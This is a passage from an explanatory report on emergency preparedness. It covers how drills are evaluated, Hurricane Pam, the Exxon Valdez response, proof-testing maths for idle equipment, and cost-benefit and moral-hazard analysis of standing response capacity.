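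Evaluators watch the exercise with a list of tasks and time limits and write down what people do. Participants discuss the exercise as soon as it ends, and the evaluators then look for the root cause of each failure. Suppose an alert due at 10:15 went out at 10:22. If the alert software needed a password that only the duty officer's supervisor had, more training for the duty officer would not have helped.

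The evaluators' findings go into an after-action report. An improvement plan lists the corrective actions, with a deadline and a responsible person for each, and the organisation is supposed to track them until they are complete. In this example, the supervisor shares the password, and the controllers repeat the call on a day when he is on leave.

HSEEP lets organisations decide which corrections need a retest of this kind. Its example of a good corrective action is a seminar to clear up confusion among the organisations that respond to chemical spills. A seminar can explain who does what, but only another exercise would show whether the confusion had gone.

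### Evaluated exercises at US nuclear plants

Every two years, the company that runs a US nuclear plant and the surrounding state and local governments respond together to a simulated accident. The NRC evaluates the company, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the governments. A failed exercise can ultimately threaten the plant's permission to run.

FEMA once judged these exercises against 34 objectives. In 2001 it replaced them with six broader areas in a notice, *Radiological Emergency Preparedness*, and it issued a corrected version in 2002. The areas cover:

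- running the emergency operation;
- deciding how to protect the public;
- carrying out those decisions;
- measuring radiation in the field;
- alerting and informing the public;
- supporting operations, such as monitoring and sheltering evacuees.

FEMA evaluates some tasks in separate drills. In a medical drill, for example, responders pick up a person from the emergency planning zone around the plant and take them to a hospital for treatment. FEMA's *2023 RPM Change Summary* (2023) specifies that the hospital should be at least five miles (8 km) outside the zone, and preferably ten. Separate drills allow closer observation, but they don't show whether a county could carry out all the tasks at once.

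FEMA's most serious findings, called Level 1 Findings, are failures that could leave it without reasonable assurance that the authorities can protect the public. Under the 2023 rules, the government concerned normally had 120 days to correct one, often by repeating that part of the exercise. If the problem persists, FEMA can withdraw its approval of the emergency plans, and the NRC can then find preparedness around the plant inadequate. If the deficiencies aren't corrected within four months of that finding, the NRC decides whether to shut the reactor down. So although the plant's owner doesn't employ the county's bus drivers, it has a strong reason to help the county prepare.

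High stakes may also make evaluators reluctant to record a serious failure, particularly if participants can correct it on the spot. Passing one exercise every two years is limited evidence that a site is prepared. A site with a 26% chance of failing each exercise would still pass ten in a row, over two decades, about one time in twenty. This calculation also assumes that exercises are as hard as accidents, but in exercises residents do not evacuate and participants generally know the date in advance.

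FEMA now uses more kinds of evidence than it did in 1998, when it relied mainly on the exercises held every two years to confirm each site's preparedness (Federal Register, 1998). Its *2021 Annual Report* also lists separate drills, plan reviews and annual letters of certification. The letters are the weakest of these, because they can show that somebody completed a task but not how well.

### Do exercises improve the response?

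Researchers often evaluate training using the four-level Kirkpatrick model. They ask whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the organisation achieved better results. For an emergency exercise, better results would mean more lives saved or less damage in a real accident, but most of the evidence concerns only the lower levels of the model.

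Few studies evaluate exercises. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises design stage* screened 2,789 articles on health exercises, read 123 in full, and found only ten that reported an evaluation. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2014) found that past evaluations were inconsistent and that little research had examined how far exercise data support the conclusions people draw from them. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) searched four databases for work published since 2013, but it looked for ways to run exercises better, not for whether exercises improve a real response.

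Studies that report benefits usually measure them before any emergency occurs. In a typical study, described in *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies*, Alim and colleagues tested participants' knowledge before and after training, scored their skills during an exercise and interviewed them about the programme. They concluded that participants were better prepared. Such a study can show that people learned something, but not that they would perform better in a disaster.

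Researchers had an unusual chance to study a real response soon after two exercises in Manchester in March 2017. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance services and hospitals dealt in real time with 187 simulated casualties. Both used a new plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take. On 22 May a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and injuring 116 others who needed medical treatment.

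Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them in Manchester. Of the 86, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups differed clearly on only one of 18 comparisons on the main measures, which included communication, equipment and the respondents' own performance. Those who had taken part in an exercise gave their personal training an average score of 3.61, against 3.06 for the others, a difference too large to dismiss as a chance result among 18 comparisons. But the groups rated their own performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94.

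The survey is therefore better evidence that the exercises raised confidence than that they improved performance. The paper overstates its results when it calls them "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, because every measure was self-reported and nobody compared treatment times or patients' survival. People also chose whether to answer. On the other hand, the groups were small enough that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected, and responders who had not attended the exercises worked beside colleagues who had. If those colleagues helped everyone, comparing the groups would understate the value of the exercises.

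The interviews contain better evidence of an effect on the response. The casualty plan was still in development when the bomb exploded. One of the 21 people interviewed said managers would not have used it that night if the Socrates exercise hadn't given them confidence in it. Another said the plan saved time because ambulance controllers didn't have to telephone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. These are personal recollections, but they describe a specific decision and a plausible way the exercise changed it.

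Socrates also seems to have helped more people than Elsa. Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, 24 said that it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who attended Elsa. Practising in real time may explain this, although Socrates was also more recent and the numbers are small. The study covered only health staff, so it does not show that the emergency services as a whole were well prepared. The public inquiry into the bombing found that fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena.

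### How an exercise can mislead

Controllers have to keep an exercise moving, which can hide a failure. In the Central City example, the worried resident's call lets the duty officer recover from a missed alarm. Without the call, the city would learn nothing about the later steps. But in a real emergency the response might have stopped at the missed alarm, so evaluators should record it as a failure even if the alert eventually goes out on time.

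Advance notice gives staff time to charge batteries, postpone leave and choose the best crew. Exercises with advance notice, such as Dynamic Monarch and, to a lesser extent, the 2012 capping drill, show what a prepared team can do. They are weaker evidence of how quickly that team could be assembled without warning on a Sunday night.

Senior decision-makers often don't take part in exercises. HSEEP calls for involving senior leaders early and often, but mainly to set priorities and guide the planning, which they can do and still send a deputy on the day. A controller playing the minister may answer the telephone at once and approve the plan, while the real decision can take weeks, as it did at the Macondo well. Mine rescue contests have a similar gap because they leave out the command centre.

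Even a realistic exercise does little good if nobody acts on the findings. Skryabina and colleagues observe that the same lessons come up repeatedly in health emergency exercises and real incidents, which suggests that organisations often fail to apply them.

### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004 more than 300 officials met in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary hurricane called Pam, which would flood New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The US Senate committee that investigated Katrina describes the exercise in *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of its report.

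State planners first asked FEMA for money in 2000 but did not receive it until 2004. They then had so little time to spend it that they used the Pam exercise to write the plan, rather than writing the plan first and then testing it, as is usual. In HSEEP's terms, this made Pam closer to a workshop than to a test.

FEMA considered the original proposal too expensive, so the planners cut six of its 14 topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the committee that other studies and plans already covered evacuation. In Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins, the committee's chair, blamed budget cuts for the omission and for the planners' decision to simulate a less severe storm. Both explanations could be true, since planners who had to cut something would naturally choose a topic that seemed to be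 covered elsewhere.

FEMA postponed a follow-up session planned for September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. The next session took place in late July 2005. Participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a hurricane's landfall, but reported that transport planning was less than 10% complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the remaining transport before Katrina struck on 29 August.

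Pam still helped. Following its draft plans, search crews carried thousands of people from flooded areas to the nearest dry ground, and responders set up two of the three planned medical staging areas. But without the buses, some survivors waited on dry ground for days with no food or water. The committee's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that officials had some success with concepts from the drafts but ignored or neglected many of the warnings.

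The Pam exercise was accurate about the need for transport. It failed because nobody had both the duty and the money to act on that finding by supplying buses.

### Plans that reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that some disaster plans are "fantasy documents", written for dangers that organisations have little experience of and may be unable to control. The plans have little practical use, but they persuade regulators, the public and sometimes the organisation itself that somebody is in control. His cases included oil companies' plans for a huge spill in Alaska, written before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and plans to evacuate part of Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant. Planners could make such tasks look manageable by comparing them with familiar ones, such as cleaning up a small spill.

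An exercise can serve the same purpose. A company that films its crew deploying new equipment on a calm day can show the film to a regulator, whether or not the crew could do the same in a storm. Clarke's argument also explains why an organisation might prefer an easy scenario without anyone intending to deceive.

Pam fits the argument poorly, because its prediction of 67,000 deaths is unlikely to have reassured anyone. The older evacuation plans fit better. A FEMA official recalled that the state felt it had evacuation under control because it had a plan, routes and maps. Yet a study published by FEMA's regional office in 2002 had found that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport. Having a plan seems to have helped justify leaving that problem out of the exercise.

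Clarke chose striking cases, so they cannot show how common fantasy documents are. A plan can both reassure people and work. The Manchester casualty plan did both, because an exercise had given managers a reason to trust it. One way to tell a useful plan from a fantasy is to check whether it has been through a test it could have failed.

### Surprise drills and tracked corrections

Defenders of exercises reply that organisers can correct these faults by holding drills unannounced, so that staff can't prepare specially, and by tracking every correction, so that managers can't drop the findings unnoticed.

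Unannounced exercises are most useful for testing the first steps of a response. A telephone call at 3am can show, for little money, how many people answer and how soon they could leave. A full-scale exercise is harder to run without warning because it may need ships, road closures and the help of several governments. Surprise exercises can also be dangerous if they take responders away from real emergencies. A sensible compromise is to test the call-out without warning and deploy the equipment on an agreed date, though this can miss problems in the handover between the two stages.

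The case for surprise rests mostly on this reasoning. None of the research above compared teams that had faced unannounced drills with teams that had practised on known dates, so it can't show how much surprise improves a later response. Unannounced drills do, however, measure more accurately how ready people are on an ordinary day.

The evidence for tracking is also indirect. In the Manchester survey, 89% of respondents who had taken part in an exercise said they understood how their organisation would address the limitations in its plans, compared with 62% of the others. The survey measured awareness and did not check whether anyone made the changes. Tracking also depends on what managers choose to record. If the corrective action is to hold a seminar, they can mark it complete when the seminar ends, even if the participants are still confused.

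A month before Katrina, Louisiana's planners knew that their transport planning was less than 10% complete. A tracking system would have recorded the gap, but someone would still have had to find the drivers and pay for the buses. FEMA's nuclear exercises go further than tracking, because a serious failure brings a deadline for correction and a possible penalty. This very probably makes corrections more likely. No US reactor accident has required an evacuation since the programme began, so it is unknown whether these measures would make one go better.

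## How readiness decays between emergencies

An exercise shows what a response team could do on one day. Over the following months, a pump can seize up, a supply contract can expire, and managers can give the team other work, while the written plan stays the same. Regular tests will reveal the broken pump, and a calendar of expiry dates can give warning before the contract ends. Gradual cuts in money and attention are harder to notice, because each may look reasonable and nobody sees the result until the next accident. Skills also fade without practice, including in mine rescue teams.

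### Hidden failures and proof tests

An emergency generator can have a flat battery for a year before anyone tries to start it, whereas a driver would discover the same fault in a car the next morning. *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of engineering slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, distinguishes known unavailability, such as time under repair, from unknown unavailability, when equipment has failed and its owner doesn't know. A proof test, which periodically checks whether idle equipment still works, limits how long a failure can go unnoticed.

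Suppose that an idle item fails at a constant rate λ, and that its owner tests it at intervals of τ and repairs any fault at once. Just after a test, the probability that the item is broken is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to about λτ just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

average unavailability ≈ λτ/2.

If an item fails once every ten years on average and is tested yearly, a failure goes undetected for about six months on average, so the item is unavailable about 5% of the time (0.1 × 1/2). Quarterly testing reduces this to about 1.25%. This approximation works only when the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests is small. If nobody tests the item for 12 years, the probability that it is broken reaches about 70% (1 − e^(−1.2)).

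These results are only as accurate as the failure rate used to calculate them. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), an industry group's guidance on safety equipment, warns that rates for similar components can easily differ from the norm by a factor of three in either direction. The 5% could therefore be anything from under 2% to 15%.

Testing too often also reduces availability, because equipment may be out of service during a test. Engineering notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add test and repair time to the formula, which then gives the test interval that maximizes availability. If each test of the item above, with any repair, takes it out of service for a day on average, the best interval is about 85 days. Weekly tests would make it unavailable one day in seven.

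The notes also include a term for faults that the test doesn't check for, which more frequent testing won't find. The hose checks at France's nuclear rapid action force, for example, covered length but not pressure.

### When a spare helps

Suppose the owner buys a second item, either item can do the job alone, and they fail independently. If the owner tests both on the same day each year, both will be broken about (λτ)²/3 of the time, or 0.33%. Multiplying their individual 5% averages gives only 0.25%, which is too low because both items are most likely to be broken just before the annual test. Testing them six months apart reduces the figure to about 0.2% with no extra tests. Staff who find a fault in one item can also check the other for it immediately.

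Spares help much less against a fault that affects all of them. Suppose that one failure in ten comes from a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel. That cause alone makes the pair unavailable 0.5% of the time and raises its total unavailability to about 0.8%. A third item brings the total down to just over 0.5%, but more copies cannot bring it below 0.5%. The French force's missing fuel containers were a shared fault, since every base lacked them at once. Buying from different suppliers or storing equipment in different places can help more than buying another copy.

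### What Alyeska had promised

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, just after midnight on 24 March 1989 and spilled 10.8 million gallons (41 million litres) of crude oil. The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which ran the trans-Alaska pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez, was responsible for the first response.

Alyeska's plan, which the state had approved in 1987, set a five-hour target for the initial response. It included a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons in the Sound, in which Alyeska expected to recover about half the oil at sea (Skinner and Reilly, 1989, *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, a report to the US president). Alyeska had told the state to expect a spill of that size once in 241 years.

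The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), which the state legislature created to investigate the accident, traced gaps in this capacity back to 1977, when oil began to flow. In December of that year, a state official checked the terminal's equipment against the list in its plan and found that 137 of 170 items were broken or missing. Earlier in 1977, a Coast Guard officer had proposed stationing two equipped barges in the Sound, one of them near Bligh Island, close to the reef, but Alyeska kept its equipment at Valdez.

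At first, a contractor supplied a full-time spill team. Alyeska replaced it with its own full-time employees, and in the early 1980s it began to rely on terminal staff who had other jobs. George Nelson, Alyeska's president at the time of the accident, defended this as more effective than a small dedicated group. James Woodle, who managed the terminal's marine operations from 1982 to 1984, disagreed. He said the average shift had shrunk from 18 people to between eight and ten, who also had to load tankers and treat ballast water, so nobody was free to maintain the spill equipment. Inspectors could see five booms, or floating barriers, lined up in storage, but according to Woodle, three of them had never been used.

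Woodle also thought the change had distorted the records. The full-time team had gone out to every patch of oil anyone saw. After the change, supervisors had to stop loading a tanker to find a crew, and they were reluctant to do so. Because the terminal didn't log spills that nobody responded to, the number of recorded spills fell, and managers took this as evidence that they needed less response capacity. In March 1986, a crew cleaning up a spill of 10 to 20 gallons left with much of the work unfinished to dock two tankers, which angered the Coast Guard.

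Some drills exposed the decline. In one, a pump truck had a dead battery and the list for calling in more staff was out of date. Alyeska did better in June 1986, but only after spending at least a week getting its equipment working. A state official suggested an unannounced drill at 10pm on 2 January. The state required an unannounced drill that autumn, but Alyeska discussed the timing with officials so that it wouldn't interrupt tanker traffic. Alyeska passed, though in one official's view "not by a wide margin".

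### The response to the *Exxon Valdez*

Alyeska's response barge was empty on the night of the accident. Workers had removed its equipment for cleaning after a small spill in January, and a storm had then damaged its bow. The barge could still sail, but several feet of snow covered much of the equipment on shore. Only one worker could operate the forklift and the crane, so he had to alternate between them. At about 4am, Alyeska moved cranes away from the barge to load pumps for emptying the tanker, because it believed the Coast Guard wanted the pumps first. The Coast Guard later said it had only suggested this.

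| Time on 24 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:04 | The tanker runs aground |
| 00:30 | Alyeska learns of the accident |
| About 05:00 | 10.1 million gallons have already escaped |
| 05:30 | Alyeska's five-hour target passes |
| 11:37 | The barge leaves the terminal |
| 14:54 | The barge reaches the tanker |

Crews didn't finish putting a boom around the tanker until 35 hours after it ran aground, according to IncidentNews' spill log *T/V Exxon Valdez* (1989). An Exxon official on board contributed to the delay by turning down earlier offers.

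The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990) concluded that the barge could have reached the Exxon Valdez within five hours if it had been loaded. The five-hour target also assumed daylight and summer weather. But the board thought the ten lost hours made no material difference because the spill was so large. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission was more optimistic, and wrote that with a well-prepared plan the oil might never have reached shore.

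The board is very probably right about the delay, since most of the oil had escaped before the barge would have arrived even if it had been on time. The weather then stayed fairly calm for about three days, so a much larger fleet might have recovered a useful amount, but Alyeska didn't have one. The two skimmers it sent with the barge could hold a total of 5,000 gallons, less than 0.1% of the spill, and Skinner and Reilly note that the barge was not certified to receive oil. Alyeska also asked to spray 50,000 gallons of dispersant on the slick, but it had less than 4,000 gallons at the terminal and no aircraft to spray it. Better maintenance would have saved hours, but Alyeska had never had the equipment to recover half of such a spill.

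### The escort system built afterwards

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Alaska gave Alyeska 38 days to improve its response, which included being able to start containing a spill within two hours. If it failed, the state could close the terminal. Alyeska modelled its new system on the one at Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Shetland, and the state later wrote many of its elements into law. The operator of a large tanker must now be able to contain and clean up 300,000 barrels within 72 hours, which is more than the roughly 257,000 barrels the *Exxon Valdez* spilled.

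Federal law also requires two tugs to escort every large loaded tanker through the Sound. The tugs can hold a tanker that loses power or steering, and if it spills oil, they are already there to raise the alarm and begin the response. Their crews are likely to discover a faulty engine or radio in their daily work. The barges, booms and skimmers are not used daily, so they still need proof tests.

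The system is still running, and a new contractor brought in newer tugs in 2018. Its equipment is much better than what Alyeska had in 1989, but no tanker has had a comparable spill in the Sound since then, so the evidence that the system could clean one up comes from drills. Cost may be the greater long-term threat to the system. The pipeline now carries roughly a quarter of the oil it carried at its 1988 peak, but each tanker still needs two tugs, so the cost per barrel rises as production falls. This gives the companies a growing reason to look for savings.

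### Masks that nobody replaced

The US Strategic National Stockpile is the federal government's reserve of medicines and medical supplies. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, it sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air. The government had bought them largely with one-off funding for pandemic influenza and did not replace most of them. In the following years, the stockpile's managers prioritized drugs and vaccines for other threats, such as anthrax and smallpox.

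When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, the Strategic National Stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 masks and 5 million expired ones. Officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion over a year of a severe pandemic. At that rate, 12 million would last little more than a day. More than 2,000 of the stockpile's ventilators were also unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer.

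Replacing the masks would have helped, but less than the outcry in 2020 suggested, because the stock of roughly 100 million held before the 2009 pandemic would have lasted about ten days. As in Prince William Sound, the reserve had been too small for the worst case even before it ran down.

In both cases readiness fell after a real response. Alyeska did not reload its barge after the January spill, and the government did not refill the stockpile after a pandemic that turned out milder than many had feared. An organisation can reduce this risk by treating a response as unfinished until it has restocked, and by setting aside the money beforehand.

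### Inspection, funding and other work

Independent inspectors can notice what managers have missed, as the French regulator's inspectors did with the fuel containers. But inspectors can lose funding and interest too. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission wrote in a summary of its findings that enforcement had declined and that both government and industry had become complacent.

Dan Lawn, who ran the state environmental department's office in Valdez, warned in 1984 about cuts to staff, training and maintenance at the terminal, and said his office had too few people to inspect it properly. Two years later, Alyeska asked the department to give a day's notice of visits where possible, and the department largely agreed. The department's commissioner at the time later said he had never considered shutting down the pipeline, which he saw as the only penalty available. Inspectors can more credibly threaten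 to fine a company for a failed drill.

Dedicated funding protects readiness from annual budget cuts, but the funding itself can be lost. In 1976 Alaska created a fund, financed by charges on tankers, that it expected would pay for some of its oversight staff. Oil companies challenged the law in court, and the state lost the fund. Even secure funding does not guarantee working equipment, since an organisation can keep paying for booms without inflating them to check that they work. A fund can also lock in spending on an outdated threat.

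Giving responders other useful work makes them cheaper to keep and can maintain their skills. But that work can displace emergency preparation, as it did at Valdez. The French nuclear emergency force limits this risk by reserving time for training and always keeping a team on call at each base. Escort tugs avoid much of this problem because their daily work keeps them beside the tankers they may have to help.

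## What readiness costs and when it is worth paying for

An organisation pays every year to keep a response team ready but benefits only if an accident happens. To decide whether to pay, it has to compare a fairly certain cost with a saving that is uncertain and could be enormous.

### The break-even chance

The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the yearly chance of an accident that the capacity could affect;
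- R, its readiness, the probability that it arrives in time and works;
- ΔL, the loss that a successful response averts;
- C, the yearly cost of keeping it ready.

On average the capacity averts a loss of p × R × ΔL a year, so

yearly net benefit = p × R × ΔL − C.

The benefit equals the cost when p reaches the break-even chance,

p* = C / (R × ΔL).

The break-even chance, p*, is useful because p is usually the hardest of the four quantities to estimate, and planners only need to judge whether p is above or below p*.

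Both p and ΔL are easy to overestimate. A submarine implosion doesn't count towards p for a rescue system, because no rescuer could help. For a capping stack, ΔL doesn't include the oil that escapes before the stack arrives.

### The US nuclear centres

The two national equipment centres for US reactors probably cost $80 million to set up and $8 million a year to run, judging by the Nuclear Energy Institute's figures. If the set-up cost is spread over 20 years without interest, C is $12 million a year, or $120,000 for each of 100 reactors. Suppose, for illustration, that R is 0.5 and that a successful response averts a loss of $100 billion. Then

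p* = $12 million / (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.00024.

The centres would pay for themselves if such an accident happened more than about once every 4,200 years across the whole fleet. For a single reactor, the break-even chance is 2.4 in a million per year.

| Assumption changed | Break-even chance for the fleet | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00024 | 4,200 years |
| 7% interest on the set-up cost | 0.00031 | 3,200 years |
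| Costs half as high | 0.00012 | 8,300 years |
| Costs ten times as high | 0.0024 | 420 years |
| R = 0.1 | 0.0012 | 830 years |
| ΔL = $10 billion | 0.0024 | 420 years |
| R = 0.1 and ΔL = $10 billion | 0.012 | 83 years |

The interest rate makes little difference compared with readiness and the averted loss, both of which are poorly known. In an audit of preliminary industry data, the NRC found that plants' portable diesel generators were 3 to 10 times as likely to fail to start as its risk models had assumed. A spare generator would cover most such failures. Mistakes by the people who connect the equipment are harder to allow for. Yadav, Hansen and colleagues (2018), in *Risk and Cost Analysis of Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction*, a study for the US Department of Energy, report that existing methods cannot properly estimate how often such mistakes would occur.

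The $12 million leaves out the portable equipment at each plant, the buildings that protect it, the connection points, staff training time and the regulator's inspections. An estimate that included those costs would also have to count accidents that plants could stop with their own equipment. For the centres alone, p covers only accidents in which a plant keeps its fuel cool for most of a day and then needs outside equipment to keep cooling it.

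Serious reactor accidents are so rare that even a break-even chance of 0.0000024 may be hard to exceed. With R at 0.5, the centres would have to prevent 1.2 of these $100 billion losses in every million years of reactor operation to break even. If a reactor's total chance of core damage were 1 in 100,000 a year (an invented figure), those 1.2 losses would be 12% of all core-damage accidents.

In Yadav and colleagues' demonstration model of one reactor, losing all alternating current accounted for 10% of core-damage risk without the plant's own portable equipment and 3% with it, which implies that the equipment cut total risk by about 7%. That probably understates its value, because the model leaves out earthquakes and floods, the main reason for buying the equipment. But the case for the centres still depends on extreme natural events adding noticeably to the risk at US plants. That is reasonable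 to believe, since Fukushima's designers underestimated the height of a tsunami by more than half, but the cost figures alone cannot establish it.

### What the calculation leaves out

Accident records rarely show whether p is above the break-even chance. Suppose 100 reactors ran for 40 years without needing outside equipment. At the usual 95% confidence level, the yearly chance of needing it could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300 per reactor, some 300 times the break-even chance.

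Planners who are unsure about p should use the average of the values they consider possible, weighted by how likely each is, rather than the most likely value. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that p for the fleet is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 200. The average is about 0.0005, which is twice the break-even chance, although the most likely value is far below break-even. Nearly all of that average comes from the pessimistic 10%, so planners have to be able to defend that figure. Otherwise, they could justify almost any expensive precaution by assuming a small chance that the danger is much greater than it seems.

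The formula also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million. Most people would pay more than $100 million to avoid that risk if the $100 billion loss would bankrupt a company or make a region uninhabitable. This is a good reason to pay for readiness even when the break-even chance is somewhat above the estimated p, but the formula can't be used to calculate how far above is acceptable.

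Deaths need a separate calculation. The NATO Submarine Rescue System costs its owners £12.6 million a year to support. If it is called to a submarine with 50 survivors once in 40 years, and R is 0.5, it saves 25 lives for about £500 million, or £20 million each. A government could probably save more lives by spending the money on safer roads. But navies ask people to serve in submarines, and may feel they owe the crews a chance of rescue whatever the cost per life saved.

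Other benefits are harder to price. Exercises can uncover faults in a plant, and p falls when the owner repairs them. If the danger is sabotage, a quick response could deter an attacker by reducing the damage an attack would cause.

Using the capacity in smaller emergencies can also offset part of its cost, as when France's nuclear force helped after cyclones. If such work is worth B a year, the break-even chance falls to (C − B) / (R × ΔL). For the US centres, other work worth $3 million a year would reduce it by a quarter, to 0.00018. But if the equipment were away on that work a quarter of the time, R would fall from 0.5 to 0.375 and the break-even chance would return to 0.00024.

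### Response or prevention

An organisation with more money could try to make an accident less likely or improve its response. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $150 billion, of which a successful response would save $100 billion. Without any response capacity, the average loss is $150 million a year. If the response has a 50% chance of succeeding (R = 0.5), the average loss falls to $100 million a year.

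A preventive measure that cuts the chance of an accident by a tenth saves $15 million a year without response capacity but only $10 million with it. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 also saves $10 million a year, but only $5 million if prevention has already halved the chance of an accident. Prevention and response capacity therefore each reduce the value of the other, and the next dollar should go to whichever would save more.

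Money will often be better spent on prevention, which also spares people the accident itself. Response capacity has the advantage when nobody knows what will cause the next accident. A sea wall stops only floods, while a portable pump can cool a reactor whether a flood, a fire or a faulty switch disabled the installed pumps.

Data on natural disasters allow a rough comparison of what preparedness costs and what it saves. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal preparedness spending in US counties with later disaster damage there, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide changes from one election to the next. A 1% increase in this spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage, about $49.4 million, in the next four-year presidential term. Each dollar therefore prevented $7.37 of damage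 in that term. The paper estimates the total saving at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and for wear on flood defences and other works.

This figure only weakly supports standing response capacity. Most of the programmes Healy and Malhotra counted reduce damage in advance, for example through flood control. When they separated out spending meant to improve the response, such as firefighter training and contingency planning, they found no significant reduction in damage. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect, and they measured damage to property and crops but not deaths, which responders may be better able to prevent.

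The $15 is also an average over past projects. Governments likely chose the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would probably save less. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15.

### Does response capacity make people careless?

Critics of standing response capacity worry that companies will neglect prevention if they expect to be rescued. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss.

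Wildfires in the western United States provide some of the best evidence. Federal agencies spent about $43 billion fighting wildfires between 1985 and 2017, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Building in Wildland-Urban Interface Areas Boosts Wildfire Costs* (2020). People who buy or approve new homes in fire-prone places do not take these costs into account.

Baylis and Boomhower (2023), in *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States*, used firefighting records to estimate how much more agencies spend on a fire when there are homes nearby, then calculated the expected cost of protecting homes in different places. For some homes, the present value of future protection is more than 20% of the home's value. Homeowners get this protection free, and the subsidy is larger where the fire hazard is higher, so it gives people a substantial incentive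 to build in dangerous places. The size of the subsidy doesn't show how many people who build there would otherwise have built somewhere safer.

A nuclear operator has less reason to be careless, because it helps pay for the equipment centres and could face a damaged reactor and a long shutdown even after a successful rescue. But response equipment can still lead people to deliberately relax other safeguards.

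Yadav and colleagues proposed using idle emergency equipment to cut running costs. In an earlier study, 63 of 79 US nuclear plants were losing money. When certain safety equipment fails, a plant must repair it within a set time or shut down, and US plants had reported 86 such shutdowns since 2010. With a portable pump standing by, the operator could argue for more repair time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction in Nuclear Power Plants* followed this up using a risk model from a working plant. In the model, positioning portable equipment and making arrangements with the off-site centres increased the time a diesel generator could be out of service by about 50%.

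Yadav and colleagues expected the plant to remain safer than it had been without the portable equipment. They also wanted a procedure for returning the equipment to emergency use, and ruled out using it to replace the plant's required safety equipment. Even with these safeguards, the proposal would lose part of the safety that the portable equipment had added. An estimate of the benefit of response equipment will be too high if it assumes that everything else stays the same.

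The higher the readiness, the more carelessness it would take to cancel the benefit. In the $150 billion example, a response with R at 0.5 reduces the average cost of an accident to $100 billion, and accidents would have to become 50% more frequent to cancel that saving. If R were only 0.1, the average cost would fall to $140 billion, and a 7% increase in accidents would cancel the saving. A poorly maintained capacity that everybody trusts can therefore be worse than having none.

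### Why voters and companies may underpay

In the same study, Healy and Malhotra examined whether voters reward governments for preparing. They compared relief and preparedness spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

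The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness over roughly the same period. Relief spending in the three years before an election rose from $5 per person for 1988 to $68 for 2004. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, though it rose to $3.55 counting grants to fire departments, which were mostly for terrorism.

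Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are "myopic" from data on how people voted, without data on their opinions. Voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, and they may not have noticed the preparedness spending. Large projects should be easier to notice, and the study found that voters did not reward them more, but it did not measure news coverage. It also covers natural disasters and presidential elections, so it provides little evidence about how governments choose to fund a submarine rescue team.

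*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults in which 69% wanted the government to prioritise disaster prevention and 20% wanted it to prioritise relief. It also reports that ballot measures to fund prevention, which test support better than a survey question does, passed as often as other measures.

Support was weaker when people had to divide a fixed sum. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to split $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave preparedness 48%. Telling people how much damage preparation could prevent raised the average amount they gave it by about $5 million. Even without that information, people gave preparedness a far larger share than the federal government did. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not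 harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, also found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief, and blamed legislators for not using that support.

The combined evidence suggests that voters value preparation but rarely see it, so politicians get little credit for it. Standing response capacity is probably even less visible than a flood wall, because the equipment is stored in a warehouse.

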